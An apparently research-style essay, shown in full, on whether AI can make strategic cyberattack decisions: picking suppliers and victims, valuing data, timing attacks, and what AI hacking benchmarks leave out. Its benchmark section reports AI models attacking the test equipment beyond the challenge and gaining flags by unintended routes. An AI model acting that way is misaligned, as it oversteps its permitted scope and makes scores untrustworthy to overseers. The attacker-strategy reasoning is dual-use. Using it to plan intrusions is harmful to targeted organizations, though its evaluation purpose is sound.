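The SolarWinds attack showed that attackers can reach many victims through a single supplier. An attacker can look for such a supplier in customer lists, press releases and contracts. It is harder to judge which supplier serves many worthwhile targets and also has a connection to them that the attacker could use. An attacker who judges wrongly could waste months on a supplier that provides no way into worthwhile targets.

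Researchers have made progress on finding the links between companies. Older text-mining methods had trouble with critical links that nobody had written down, according to *Supply Chain Network Extraction and Entity Classification Leveraging Large Language Models* (2024). *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) used archived company websites to map the semiconductor industry, including who supplies, owns or works with whom. It reports that about 92% of the links it identified were right (precision of 0.92), but that it missed about 35% of those it should have found (recall of 0.65).

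The links the method misses might be the ones an attacker wants most. It relies on what companies publish about themselves, and a company has little reason to disclose which contractor can log in to its network.

Even a complete map of supplier relationships wouldn't show how useful each supplier is to an attacker. In a hypothetical example, a caterer with 500 corporate customers has more links than a payroll software company with 50, but the software company may have working access to all 50 of its customers. Existing tests don't capture this difference. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025), for example, has models answer yes or no to whether one company supplies another, which leaves out how much the supplier matters.

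No public test seems to measure whether a model can identify a supplier whose compromise would reach many firms. Asking about SolarWinds would be a poor test, because every current model's training data includes accounts of that attack.

### What matters to the business

An attacker who wants money needs to know what the victim would pay to protect, and a spy needs to know which files contain the information a government wants. Some of this is public, such as a company's revenue or the date of a merger, but much of it, such as the state of the backups, is visible only from inside the network. An attacker who misjudges what matters steals worthless files or demands a sum the victim won't pay.

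Carlini and colleagues come closest to testing this. They used about half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a stand-in for what an intruder might find. Their simpler task was to find passwords. A standard commercial tool for detecting leaks found just over 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its flags were correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the model cost $60 to $100.

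Finding passwords is a way of collecting information. In a task closer to deciding which information matters, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly worked out from hints spread over many messages that one man was having an affair with a coworker. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars at the time.

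This is impressive, but it's only one success, and nobody has a list of every damaging secret in the Enron emails, so we can't tell how many the model missed. False alarms were a problem in a related test, where a model searched a million random images from the web for sensitive financial information. It flagged 210, of which only 12 were real. At about one cent per image, the search cost more than $800 per real find, though prices have fallen since.

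Carlini and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone would pay to keep such a secret, and a sensitive file isn't necessarily valuable. The experiments show that a model can recognize what most people would consider private, but not that it can pick the files that matter to a particular attacker.

### Defenders can research themselves

An organization can use the same skills to find out what outsiders can learn about it. The German phishing study collected this information as a by-product, covering 4,010 employees for about $120, including the cost of writing the emails. A company could also have a model search its own email for passwords and delete them before an intruder arrives. If the Enron results hold, the model would find about twice as many passwords as the standard tool.

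Czybik and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary personal details from public pages, but they accept that universities and public bodies can't hide who works there. In their data, the people with the most information online were the least likely to click, which suggests that the number of exposed facts alone is a poor measure of risk.

Defenders have the large advantage of being able to check a model's answers. A company has records of its machines, staff and suppliers, so if a model lists a server that doesn't exist or someone who left two years ago, an employee can correct the error by asking a colleague. An attacker risks being noticed each time they contact the company to check a fact.

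## How do attackers decide which access to use and when to act?

Attackers have to weigh what they can gain by acting now against what they might lose by revealing themselves. An attacker with only one way into an important network may do best to wait for an occasion that matters, perhaps for years. There is little reason to wait if the attacker expects to lose the access soon or could easily replace it.

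A campaign uses up access, staff time and secrecy. Even unused access can disappear, because companies patch servers and employees change passwords. Staff time limits how many networks a group can explore at once, so while the invented ransomware group explores three companies' networks, some of its other 37 ways in will stop working. Nearly everything an intruder does puts secrecy at risk, because a defender might notice any login or copied file.

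An attack group usually can't preserve its access, its staff time and its secrecy all at once. If it hurries, it gets through more companies before its passwords expire, but it is easier to notice. If it moves slowly to stay hidden, it ties up staff and may lose the access anyway.

### The military targeting cycle

Armed forces faced similar decisions long before computers, and the US military has a formal six-phase procedure for them, the joint targeting cycle. The commander sets objectives, and staff draw up and rank possible targets. Analysts then work out which weapons or other capabilities suit each target. The commander approves a plan and assigns forces, units carry it out, and staff assess the results before the cycle starts again. Planners also weigh the intelligence they would lose by striking a target. For example, if they destroy an enemy's radio station, they can no longer listen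 to its transmissions.

The steps that Lockheed Martin's researchers borrowed for their attack chain belong mostly to the fifth phase, after the commander has set the objectives and priorities. This may help explain why the attack chain covers so little of how targets are chosen.

Timing is harder for hackers than for bomber crews. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) explains that a bomb is just as destructive if the enemy sees it coming. Hackers, however, do their damage through the victim's own machines, so a victim who notices them in time can shut them out and stop the attack.

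### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's earlier article, *The Subversive Trilemma*, builds a theory on this dependence. It treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly turning an adversary's own systems against it. In this theory, three things limit what an operation can achieve. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect. Intensity covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's hold over the hacked system and over the consequences.

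Improving speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. An attacker who works faster has less time to study the system, so makes more mistakes and gets caught more often. More intense effects require deeper or wider access, which takes time to get and gives more people a chance to notice. Tighter control requires more study and usually means attacking fewer or less sensitive targets. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, combined an intense effect with careful control, but took about five years to develop.

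Maschmeyer concludes that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to do much for a state's political goals. He tests this on five operations against Ukraine, including two attacks on its power grid that he attributes to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off substations by hand. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center. The attackers also wiped computers and flooded a call center with calls to slow the recovery. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

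Sandworm's 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies took 19 months to prepare, by Maschmeyer's count. The group sent phishing emails to the companies' employees in May 2014, took about five months to reach the control systems, and spent another 14 months learning to operate them. SANS and E-ISAC consider patient reconnaissance, more than any of their tools, the attackers' greatest strength.

The attackers were also lucky. All of the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none of them acted on it.

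The second attack came just before midnight on December 17, 2016, and cut power to part of Kyiv for 75 minutes. This time the attackers used software they had built for the attack. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the first attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that work that took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds in 2016. The security company Dragos believes the power cut was only a first step, and that the attackers then tried to disable protective equipment so that the grid might suffer physical damage. That attempt failed because, according to Maschmeyer, the attackers had the wrong addresses for the devices.

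| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, by Maschmeyer's count | 19 months | 31 months |
| Preparation, by investigators' dates | roughly 7 to 9 months | at least 2 months, perhaps 11 |
| Method | 20 people working by hand | purpose-built software |
| Power restored after | up to 6 hours | 75 minutes |
| Attempt at lasting damage | destroyed some control equipment | failed |

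Maschmeyer sees the comparison as confirming the trilemma, because the attackers aimed for a more intense effect in 2016 but took longer and had less control. This reading holds only if intensity means the effect they attempted. The effect they achieved was smaller than in 2015, so the second attack was slower, weaker and less controlled, which is little evidence of a trade-off. If a failed attempt at something bigger counts as high intensity, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

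The preparation times are also uncertain. The 31-month count seems to start from the same May 2014 emails as the 19-month count, so it includes all the work on the first attack. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) dates the second intrusion to between January and October 2016. SANS and E-ISAC trace the first to a wave of break-ins in the spring of 2015. On these dates, the second attack may have been quicker. Maschmeyer's longer count is still a reasonable measure of how long the group spent learning about power grids, but it doesn't show that the second operation was slower.

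How damaging the attacks look also depends on what one measures. Maschmeyer considers the strategic benefit of both negligible and notes that the first, in 2015, affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population. But Lee and Conway note that the companies lost their automated controls for almost a year after that attack. The length of the power outage, six hours, therefore understates the damage.

Maschmeyer's better evidence comes from two later Sandworm operations, because both used largely the same code. Sandworm prepared NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself, in about six months. In June 2017, NotPetya reached 65 countries, including Russia, and cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its annual economic output. Sandworm took about a year to prepare the next one, BadRabbit, and controlled its spread much better, but hit only about 200 targets. However, these are only two operations by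 one group, and NotPetya did a great deal of damage even though Sandworm lost control of it.

Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control, so finding these trade-offs in hacking doesn't show that they come from subversion. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some attackers care much less about it than others. He also thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach thousands of victims at once and the combined effect of many small operations. Maschmeyer replies that secrecy is a precondition for all hacking, and that attackers who go after more victims have less control over the effects.

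They also disagree about AI. Maschmeyer thinks it may help attackers control large operations but will also help defenders detect them, so the trade-offs will remain. Healey doubted this in 2022 because few organizations could afford AI-driven defenses. AI has become much cheaper since then, but the Ukrainian companies' failure to act in 2015 suggests that better detection isn't always enough.

In the 45-second attack, automation saved less than an hour of an operation that took many months, so it hardly affected speed in Maschmeyer's sense. But it meant the attackers didn't need 20 people at the controls, and they could reuse the software against other substations with the same equipment. To make such an attack much faster overall, AI would have to shorten the months spent learning how a particular grid works.

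### When is it worth waiting?

The trilemma is about preparing an operation. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) assume the attacker already has working access and ask when to use it.

In their model, time passes in rounds of, for example, a year. Each year the attacker can see how much there is to gain from acting now, which Axelrod and Iliev call the stakes. The attacker doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. The best policy is therefore to set a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it. The model needs six quantities:

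- p is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold.
- G is the average size of the stakes when they do.
- S, or stealth, is the chance that the access still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- w is how much a gain next year is worth today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
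- V is the total value of having the access.

With probability p, the attacker acts and gains G on average. The access then survives with probability S, in which case it is worth V again next year, or wV in today's terms. Acting is therefore worth G + wSV. With probability 1 − p, the attacker waits, gains nothing this year, and still has the access next year with probability P. Waiting is worth wPV. Together, this gives:

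V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

V appears on both sides because an attacker who still has the access next year faces the same decision again. Solving for V gives:

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a fair die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Suppose w and P are both 0.9 and S is 0.5 (all figures in these examples are illustrative). An attacker who acts on 3 or more does so two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time, so pG is 3. The denominator is 1 − 0.81 + 0.24 = 0.43, which makes V about 6.98. The table shows this calculation for every threshold, and for access much less likely to survive use.

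| Act when the die shows at least | p | G | V if S = 0.5 | V if S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.36 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 6.80 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | **6.98** | 4.92 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 6.76 | **4.95** |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 5.91 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 4.00 | 3.39 |

The attacker should act on 3 or more if the access has a 50% chance of surviving use, but wait for 4 or more if the chance is only 20%.

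This is because acting lowers the chance of still having the access next year from P to S, which loses the attacker w(P − S)V on average. When S is 0.5, the loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5, so it is worth acting for a gain of 3 but not for 2. When S is 0.2, the loss rises to about 3.1, and a gain of 3 is no longer quite enough.

Stealth and persistence both make access more valuable, but stealth favors using it sooner and persistence favors waiting. An attacker can use access for small gains when it is likely to survive being used, and can wait for a big gain when the access will last for years unused.

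The best time to act also depends on how much the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev also consider a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they think is closer to international politics, where a few events matter far more than the rest. With S at 0.5, the attacker should now act only on the top two faces, or one year in three. By contrast, a criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers earns about the same every week. When stakes are constant, the best policy is to start immediately and continue for as long as possible.

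The same reasoning can help an attacker choose between two ways in, such as the invented ransomware group's password and unpatched server at the car parts maker. Suppose the password has a 50% chance of lasting until the next round if the group leaves it alone and 40% if the group uses it. Using it then lowers the expected value of later rounds by only about 0.5, which is less than even a roll of 1 is worth, so the group should use it on any roll. If the server has the values from the last column of the table, the group should wait for a roll of 4 or higher before using it. But the two aren't independent, since a company that catches someone misusing a password may search its whole network and patch the server too.

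Attackers do sometimes behave as the model predicts when their access is about to disappear. In 2021, hackers probably linked to the Chinese government were quietly using unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to spy on a small number of organizations. According to Maschmeyer, they expanded to many more victims after the security company Volexity detected them. Healey puts the total at over 30,000 servers. Once Volexity knew about the flaws, a patch was bound to follow, so the hackers had little to lose by exploiting them widely.

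### What if AI makes access cheap to replace?

An attacker who can replace lost access loses only what the replacement costs. In the example with S at 0.2, suppose the attacker can immediately buy equally good access for 1 point. The hidden price of acting falls from 3.1 to 0.63, so the attacker should act on every roll. If the replacement costs 3 points, the hidden price is 1.89, and the attacker should act on rolls of 2 or more. Cheap replacement therefore leads to more frequent attacks for smaller gains.

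AI could also make access expire sooner, because defenders and rival attackers can use it to find the same flaws. Axelrod and Iliev made a similar argument about the growing market for unknown software flaws. The more people search, the more likely someone else is to find a given flaw, and the sooner its owner should use it. This risk was small when they wrote, with only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers rediscovered independently within three years, but people did most of the searching then. If P in the example fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the best threshold would fall from 4 to 2, and the access would be worth about 4.3 instead of 4.95.

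This may not change much for ordinary criminals. Brokers already sell access to many companies cheaply, and a gang that can buy more at any time has little reason to save what it has. The effect could be much larger for a spy service that wants access to one particular ministry and can't buy it. But AI would have to find a new way into that same ministry, which would probably be watching more closely after the last intrusion.

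New access also doesn't replace everything an attacker loses. The group that attacked Ukraine's grid had spent months learning how the control systems worked, and it couldn't have learned that from a new password.

### Can attackers really plan this way?

The most obvious objection to the model is that nobody knows the numbers it needs. A University of Kent blog post criticized it for having users guess some probabilities and then "measure some unmeasurables," such as the effect of an attack. Axelrod and Iliev agree that estimating gains and losses is the hardest part. Stuxnet's designers, for example, probably didn't expect the code to escape and may have given too little weight to the precedent they were setting for industrial sabotage.

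Misjudging stealth may not matter much. In the die example, an attacker who believes S is 0.5 when it is 0.2 will act on a 3 instead of waiting for a 4, and will lose less than 1% of the access's value. Misjudging the stakes is more serious. An attacker who holds out for a 6 loses almost a third of the value, and a government in a real crisis can't be sure whether the current stakes are a 4 or a 6, or whether something worse will happen next year.

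This uncertainty also makes the model hard to test. In 2012, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The attack was easy to notice, which should have been a reason to wait, so Axelrod and Iliev infer that Iran must have considered the stakes very high. They suggest that China routinely spied on American companies because the hackers expected either to lose their access soon or to go undetected. Both explanations are plausible, but when stakes, stealth and persistence are all unknown, some combination of them can usually make an attack look sensible afterwards.

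Axelrod and Iliev do criticize the timing of one decision, though it was an export ban and not a cyberattack. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days. But other countries then invested in their own production, and China lost a source of pressure that might have lasted for years. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important.

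The model also leaves out the work attackers must do while they wait, such as checking that their access still works and keeping up with changes in the network. Waiting also leaves them unsure whether the attack will work. The United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and power grid, but never carried it out. Maschmeyer points out that nobody can know how much of it would have succeeded.

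Finally, real organizations rarely calculate the best moment to act. They act because their leaders want results by a certain date, or because a team has finished its work and wants to use it. The 2016 attack in Kyiv is hard to explain as good timing. It came late on a Saturday night, when most businesses were closed and most people asleep, and it revealed software that had taken a long time to build. A Ukrainian official suggested to Maschmeyer that it was meant to frighten people just before Christmas. Others think it was a test, though Robert Lee told Maschmeyer that it would be "extraordinarily weird" to stage an entire attack just to test something.

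## Which of these decisions do tests of AI hacking include?

Most tests of AI hacking include none of the four strategic decisions. A few newer tests let the AI system choose which machines to attack and in what order, but the designers still choose the target organization, define success and give the system no reason to wait. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) and found that they mostly measure how well AI can build exploits.

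### What a CTF settles before the model starts

Suppose a designer builds a small online shop, hides a string of text called a flag in its customer database, and tells an AI model to find it. This is a typical test format. The designer has already chosen the target, so the model can't reject the shop as too small. The designer has also chosen the goal, so the model earns full marks for finding the flag, whereas a real intruder would have to judge whether anyone would pay for the customer records.

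The targets in these tests also have a way in. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) used 100 exercises from a practice site for high school students. Each exercise came with a written problem and a correct answer, and the researchers removed some that nobody could solve. Removing them makes sense in a test of technical skill, but it leaves out the decision of when to give up.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a usable flaw, and that two weeks of searching would find such a flaw four times out of five. After two weeks without success, the chance that a flaw exists has dropped to about 8%, and the attacker should probably move on. In a CTF, that chance starts at 100% and stays there, so it always makes sense to keep trying until the time or budget runs out.

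Mistakes in a CTF have few consequences. Usually no one is defending the target, so the model can make many clumsy attempts without being locked out. Finding the flag in the last minute is worth as much as finding it in the first. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the stakes are constant, so the best policy is to start immediately.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tests for AI leave out the choice of which challenges to work on. Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTFExplorer* that players in human competitions face many challenges at once and have to decide where to spend their time without knowing which ones they can solve. The usual AI benchmarks present one vulnerable service at a time and stop when the model finds the flag or fails.

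### Why designers settle so much in advance

The main reason is automatic scoring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, averages its capture-the-flag results over five or ten runs per model. If success were a matter of opinion, an expert would have to read every run.

Designers also want to compare models fairly. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark of the same name, argues that finding new flaws in real-world systems is good evidence of ability but a poor basis for comparison, because the results depend on which system somebody picked, on timing and on luck. Irregular therefore gives every model the same system, objective and starting position. This is reasonable, but it treats the choice of target and the timing as noise, although a test of strategic judgment would have to measure both.

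The law is a harder limit, because researchers can't let a model choose a real company and break into it without permission. If they ask some companies for permission first, the model can choose only among those that agree. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on isolated machines and restricted the AI systems to targets built for the benchmark.

A multiple-choice test avoids the legal problem. OCCULT, a 2025 MITRE project, includes one on attackers' tactics, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. In principle, such a test could include questions about strategic decisions, such as which of four machines to explore next. But the test's writer has to mark one answer as correct, and the options already narrow the decision to four machines. Rodriguez and colleagues also say it is hard to write questions that a model can't answer from memory.

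### Google DeepMind's attempt to cover the whole attack

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to derive their tests from real attacks. They started with more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They used these cases and records of past break-ins to identify seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of abusing flawed websites, and exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

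They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type. As a check, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and expenses that a typical Google specialist would need, without AI, for each stage of the attack chain in repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and reconnaissance in seven. Across all 13, weaponization took about 36% of the resources on average and reconnaissance about 19%.

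These figures show that reconnaissance takes a lot of work, but they don't show that good strategic decisions are hard to make. The experts had detailed descriptions of what the original attackers did at each stage, so they could estimate the labor of gathering the information without having to choose a victim or work out which facts would matter.

Rodriguez and colleagues include choosing the targets where a flaw would have the most impact in their list of bottlenecks for attacks that use unknown flaws. But none of the four groups of skills they scored covers that choice.

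The scoring used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Each challenge gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, and allowed it 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 11.11% on gathering information, 6.25% on exploiting flaws, 30% on writing malware and 40% on avoiding detection and attribution.

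The two lowest rates don't show that the model was better at reconnaissance than at exploitation. The reconnaissance rate of 11.11% would match one success in nine, and the exploitation rate of 6.25% would match one in sixteen. If the groups were that small, one more success at exploitation would have reversed the order.

Rodriguez and colleagues called reconnaissance under-researched and said AI showed significant potential there. The low score hardly supports the claim about AI's potential. Their records of misuse are better evidence for it, since people were already using AI to research defense organizations, their staff and computer systems.

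Newer models have long surpassed these scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 challenges that each test a fairly narrow skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. But it averaged only 52% on evasion, almost the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is probably the category where a careless action hurts an attacker most, so greater technical skill may not have made the newer model much more cautious.

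### Choosing among machines

Some newer tests give the model more than one target. Rani and colleagues put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and didn't tell the models which services were there or what was wrong with them. The best of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro, found 11 of the 40 flags and none of the others found more than eight, though stronger models have come out since.

The invented ransomware group also has 40 options, but unlike a model in this test, it can work on only three. Rani and colleagues' program for running the models queues every service it finds and gives each one its own budget, so working on one service leaves no less for the others. Every service has a flag, and all flags count the same, so there is no wrong service to attack. Four of the six models worked through all 40.

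The models partly control when to give up on a service. They can request a larger budget if it looks promising, but the program also abandons services by a fixed rule when several attempts find nothing serious.

Rani and colleagues report a measure called exploration efficiency, the share of explored services that a model solves. It sounds like a measure of target selection, but for a model that explores everything, it is just the success rate. (For Gemini 3 Pro, they report 64.5%, which is hard to reconcile with 11 flags from 40 services.)

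AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is a better test of choosing among machines, because 113 of the 156 machines in its eight simulated company networks are decoys that lead nowhere. The AI system starts with only an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as it can within 500 steps and two hours. Any steps it uses on decoys leave fewer for the other machines.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex program, had an average success rate of 31.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the AI systems wasted many steps on machines without a usable weakness. The systems often failed to rank machines by what each might lead to, as an experienced human tester would. In one case, they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically for the passwords that would have opened the next system.

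Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with hints. A map of the network helped several of the systems only a little. When the researchers told the systems about specific weaknesses as well, the best success rate rose to 46.3%. The best system still failed at more than half of the tasks with many of the choices already made for it, so poor choices explain only some of the failures. The hints also contained technical information, so better choices don't account for all of the improvement.

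Some of the networks also contain honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. In some of these networks, another AI agent plays a defender who reacts to suspicious activity. The attacking AI systems repeatedly set off the honeypots. But the score depends on how many machines a system takes over, so attracting attention lowers it only if the defender stops the system.

### Choosing a route through one organization

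Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test built around decisions during an attack. Irregular studies a real incident and maps the decisions the attackers faced in an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated network to match. The model encounters dead ends, monitoring software that reacts to its actions, and simulated employees who may become suspicious. It has to decide when to stop exploring one machine and move to another, and sometimes when to contact an employee.

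Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex didn't complete any of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, Irregular's latest figure, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

This is some of the best evidence that models are getting better at planning within an attack, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better decisions. A model with better technical skills would also complete more scenarios. Irregular says it records wrong turns and departures from the best decision, which would help separate planning from technical skill, but its results for GPT-6 Astra are overall success rates. Irregular also keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize them, so outsiders can't check whether they agree with its idea of the best decision.

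FrontierCyber, which Irregular released in June 2026, uses real phones, databases and other software instead of simulated networks. Nobody plants a flaw, so the model has to decide where to look. When Irregular asked models to steal a file from a phone, for example, the models surveyed the parts of the system that might give them access and picked a few to examine closely. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

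Some of these challenges might have no solution, which makes them more like real targets. But a model that correctly concludes that a phone is too well protected still fails the challenge. Irregular gives some credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw, but that doesn't reward a good decision to stop. Irregular mentions penalties for detection only as a possible addition.

FrontierCyber also shows how hard it is to predict which targets will be difficult, something attackers have to do when they choose between victims. Irregular rates each challenge before any model tries it. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the ratings were of some use, but they were a poor guide to the relative difficulty of the rest.

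AISI has built its own series of cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers the first two, a 32-step attack on a company network called The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. The model starts with access to the network. AISI reported that by May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts.

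The latest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

This is strong evidence that the newest models can find a route through an unfamiliar network and put the steps in a workable order. It also suggests that the weak results on the other benchmarks are out of date, since AgentCyberRange's best result comes from GPT-5.5 and CTFExplorer's from Gemini 3 Pro. However, AISI chose the network and the objective.

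### Do models fail because they look in the wrong place?

*Watching Agents Work*, by Tarun Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery, suggests that AI has little trouble choosing where to look. General-purpose models attacked 54 websites without hints or access to the source code, and Koyalwar read the logs of the failures, which also happened to number 54. In 46 of them, the model targeted the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack, and in only one the model failed to find the flaw.

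The models usually matched a website to similar cases and tried a likely flaw. This was faster and cheaper than working through the site systematically, which they rarely did. Many failures were simple execution errors. For example, one model read the correct address in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to a different one.

However, the study covers only a small part of what an attacker has to decide. Koyalwar gave the models each website, so they never had to choose a target, and every website was a test site with a flaw to find. He also classified the failures himself, and another reader might separate discovery failures from execution failures differently. He tested Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic's stronger Mythos and Fable models refused to do the work.

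Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite in the part of their benchmark that uses real web applications, where most failures came from not exploring enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the AI systems which pages had flaws raised their success rates by up to 22 percentage points.

The size of the targets probably explains the difference. A small practice website has few places to look, so a good guess is often enough, but a large application has many features that appear only after a user logs in or places an order. A company's whole network is larger still. The result from Liu and colleagues is therefore probably a better guide to real attacks, though stronger models may have narrowed the gap.

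Finding a flag also isn't always proof of a successful attack. In Koyalwar's logs, half of the successes departed from the designers' intended route. On some websites, a model could get the flag without exploiting anything, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. Automatic scoring counts all of these as successes.

Sometimes the models attacked the equipment running the test instead of the website. This happened most often when a challenge had no solution. Nobody had told the models that the equipment was off limits, and Koyalwar thinks they took it for part of the challenge. He suggests that if a model can't find the intended route and isn't allowed to give up, it will look for another target. A real attacker who did this could end up in the network of an organization they had good reason to leave alone.

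### What the tests leave to the model

The table compares the tests by how much they leave to the model.

| Test | Who picks the target? | Are there false leads? | What does a wrong choice cost? | Can stopping or waiting be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CTF | the designer | usually few | time or steps | no |
| CTFExplorer | the designer picks the environment, and a program queues every service | yes, but every service has a flag | part of that service's own budget | stopping saves effort but earns nothing |
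| AgentCyberRange | the designer picks the network, and the model picks machines | yes, 113 of 156 machines | steps, and sometimes a defender's reaction | it can be right to abandon a machine, but there is a two-hour limit |
| CyScenarioBench | the designer picks the organization, and the model picks a route | yes | a dead end, suspicion or a reaction from monitoring software | it can be right to delay a step, but not to abandon the attack |
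| FrontierCyber | the designer picks the system, and the model picks where to look | yes, and there may be no solution | time and computing power | stopping earns nothing |
| AISI's first two ranges | the designer | The Last Ones has a planted route | steps, with no penalty for alerts | no |
| Zero Energy | the designer picks the network, and the model finds a route | there is no planted route | time, and stronger controls to get past | success means completing the attack |

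The tests now partly measure two kinds of strategic decision. One is which access to pursue, since a model has to choose among machines and order its steps. The other is what to learn inside a network, such as whether to search a wiki for passwords. In both cases, the score mixes the quality of the decision with the technical skill needed to carry it out. A model that chooses the right machine but fails to break into it gets no more credit for that machine than one that never tried.

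None of these tests covers the choice of which organization to attack. In AgentCyberRange, a model can discover that a machine is a decoy, which makes the right choice clear. But the 40 companies the ransomware group is choosing among all have something worth stealing, so a model that is good at spotting decoys might not help the group choose.

The tests also don't measure whether a model can judge the value of what it finds. Ransom demands vary enormously, but a flag has no price for the model to estimate. Some tests do require a model to recognize that a password or document is useful for the next step. That is a narrower skill than estimating what a company would pay to get its files back, or judging which files a foreign government would want.

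The tests include almost no decisions about when to attack. CyScenarioBench includes some decisions about when to contact people, but these concern getting through one attack, not choosing when it would be most worthwhile. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid could get in and wait for a better moment, but a model that did this in AgentCyberRange would run out of time after two hours and get a low score.

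David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, is even more critical of current tests. "We're testing maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities," he says in Axios' July 2026 article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. That is a fair description of what the tests cover before an attack begins, but it is too harsh on Zero Energy, which came later and requires a complete attack on a defended network.

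## In real attacks that used AI, who made the strategic decisions?

In most documented attacks, people chose the victims and AI did much of the work that followed. Some criminals also let AI decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. In a few cases AI seems to have picked the targets, mostly by looking for vulnerable software rather than by judging which organizations were worth attacking.

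In real attacks, no test designer makes the strategic decisions in advance. Most of what we know about these attacks comes from AI companies that monitor their customers and from security researchers who find files that attackers left exposed.

### GTG-1002: people chose the victims

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organizations in several countries. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

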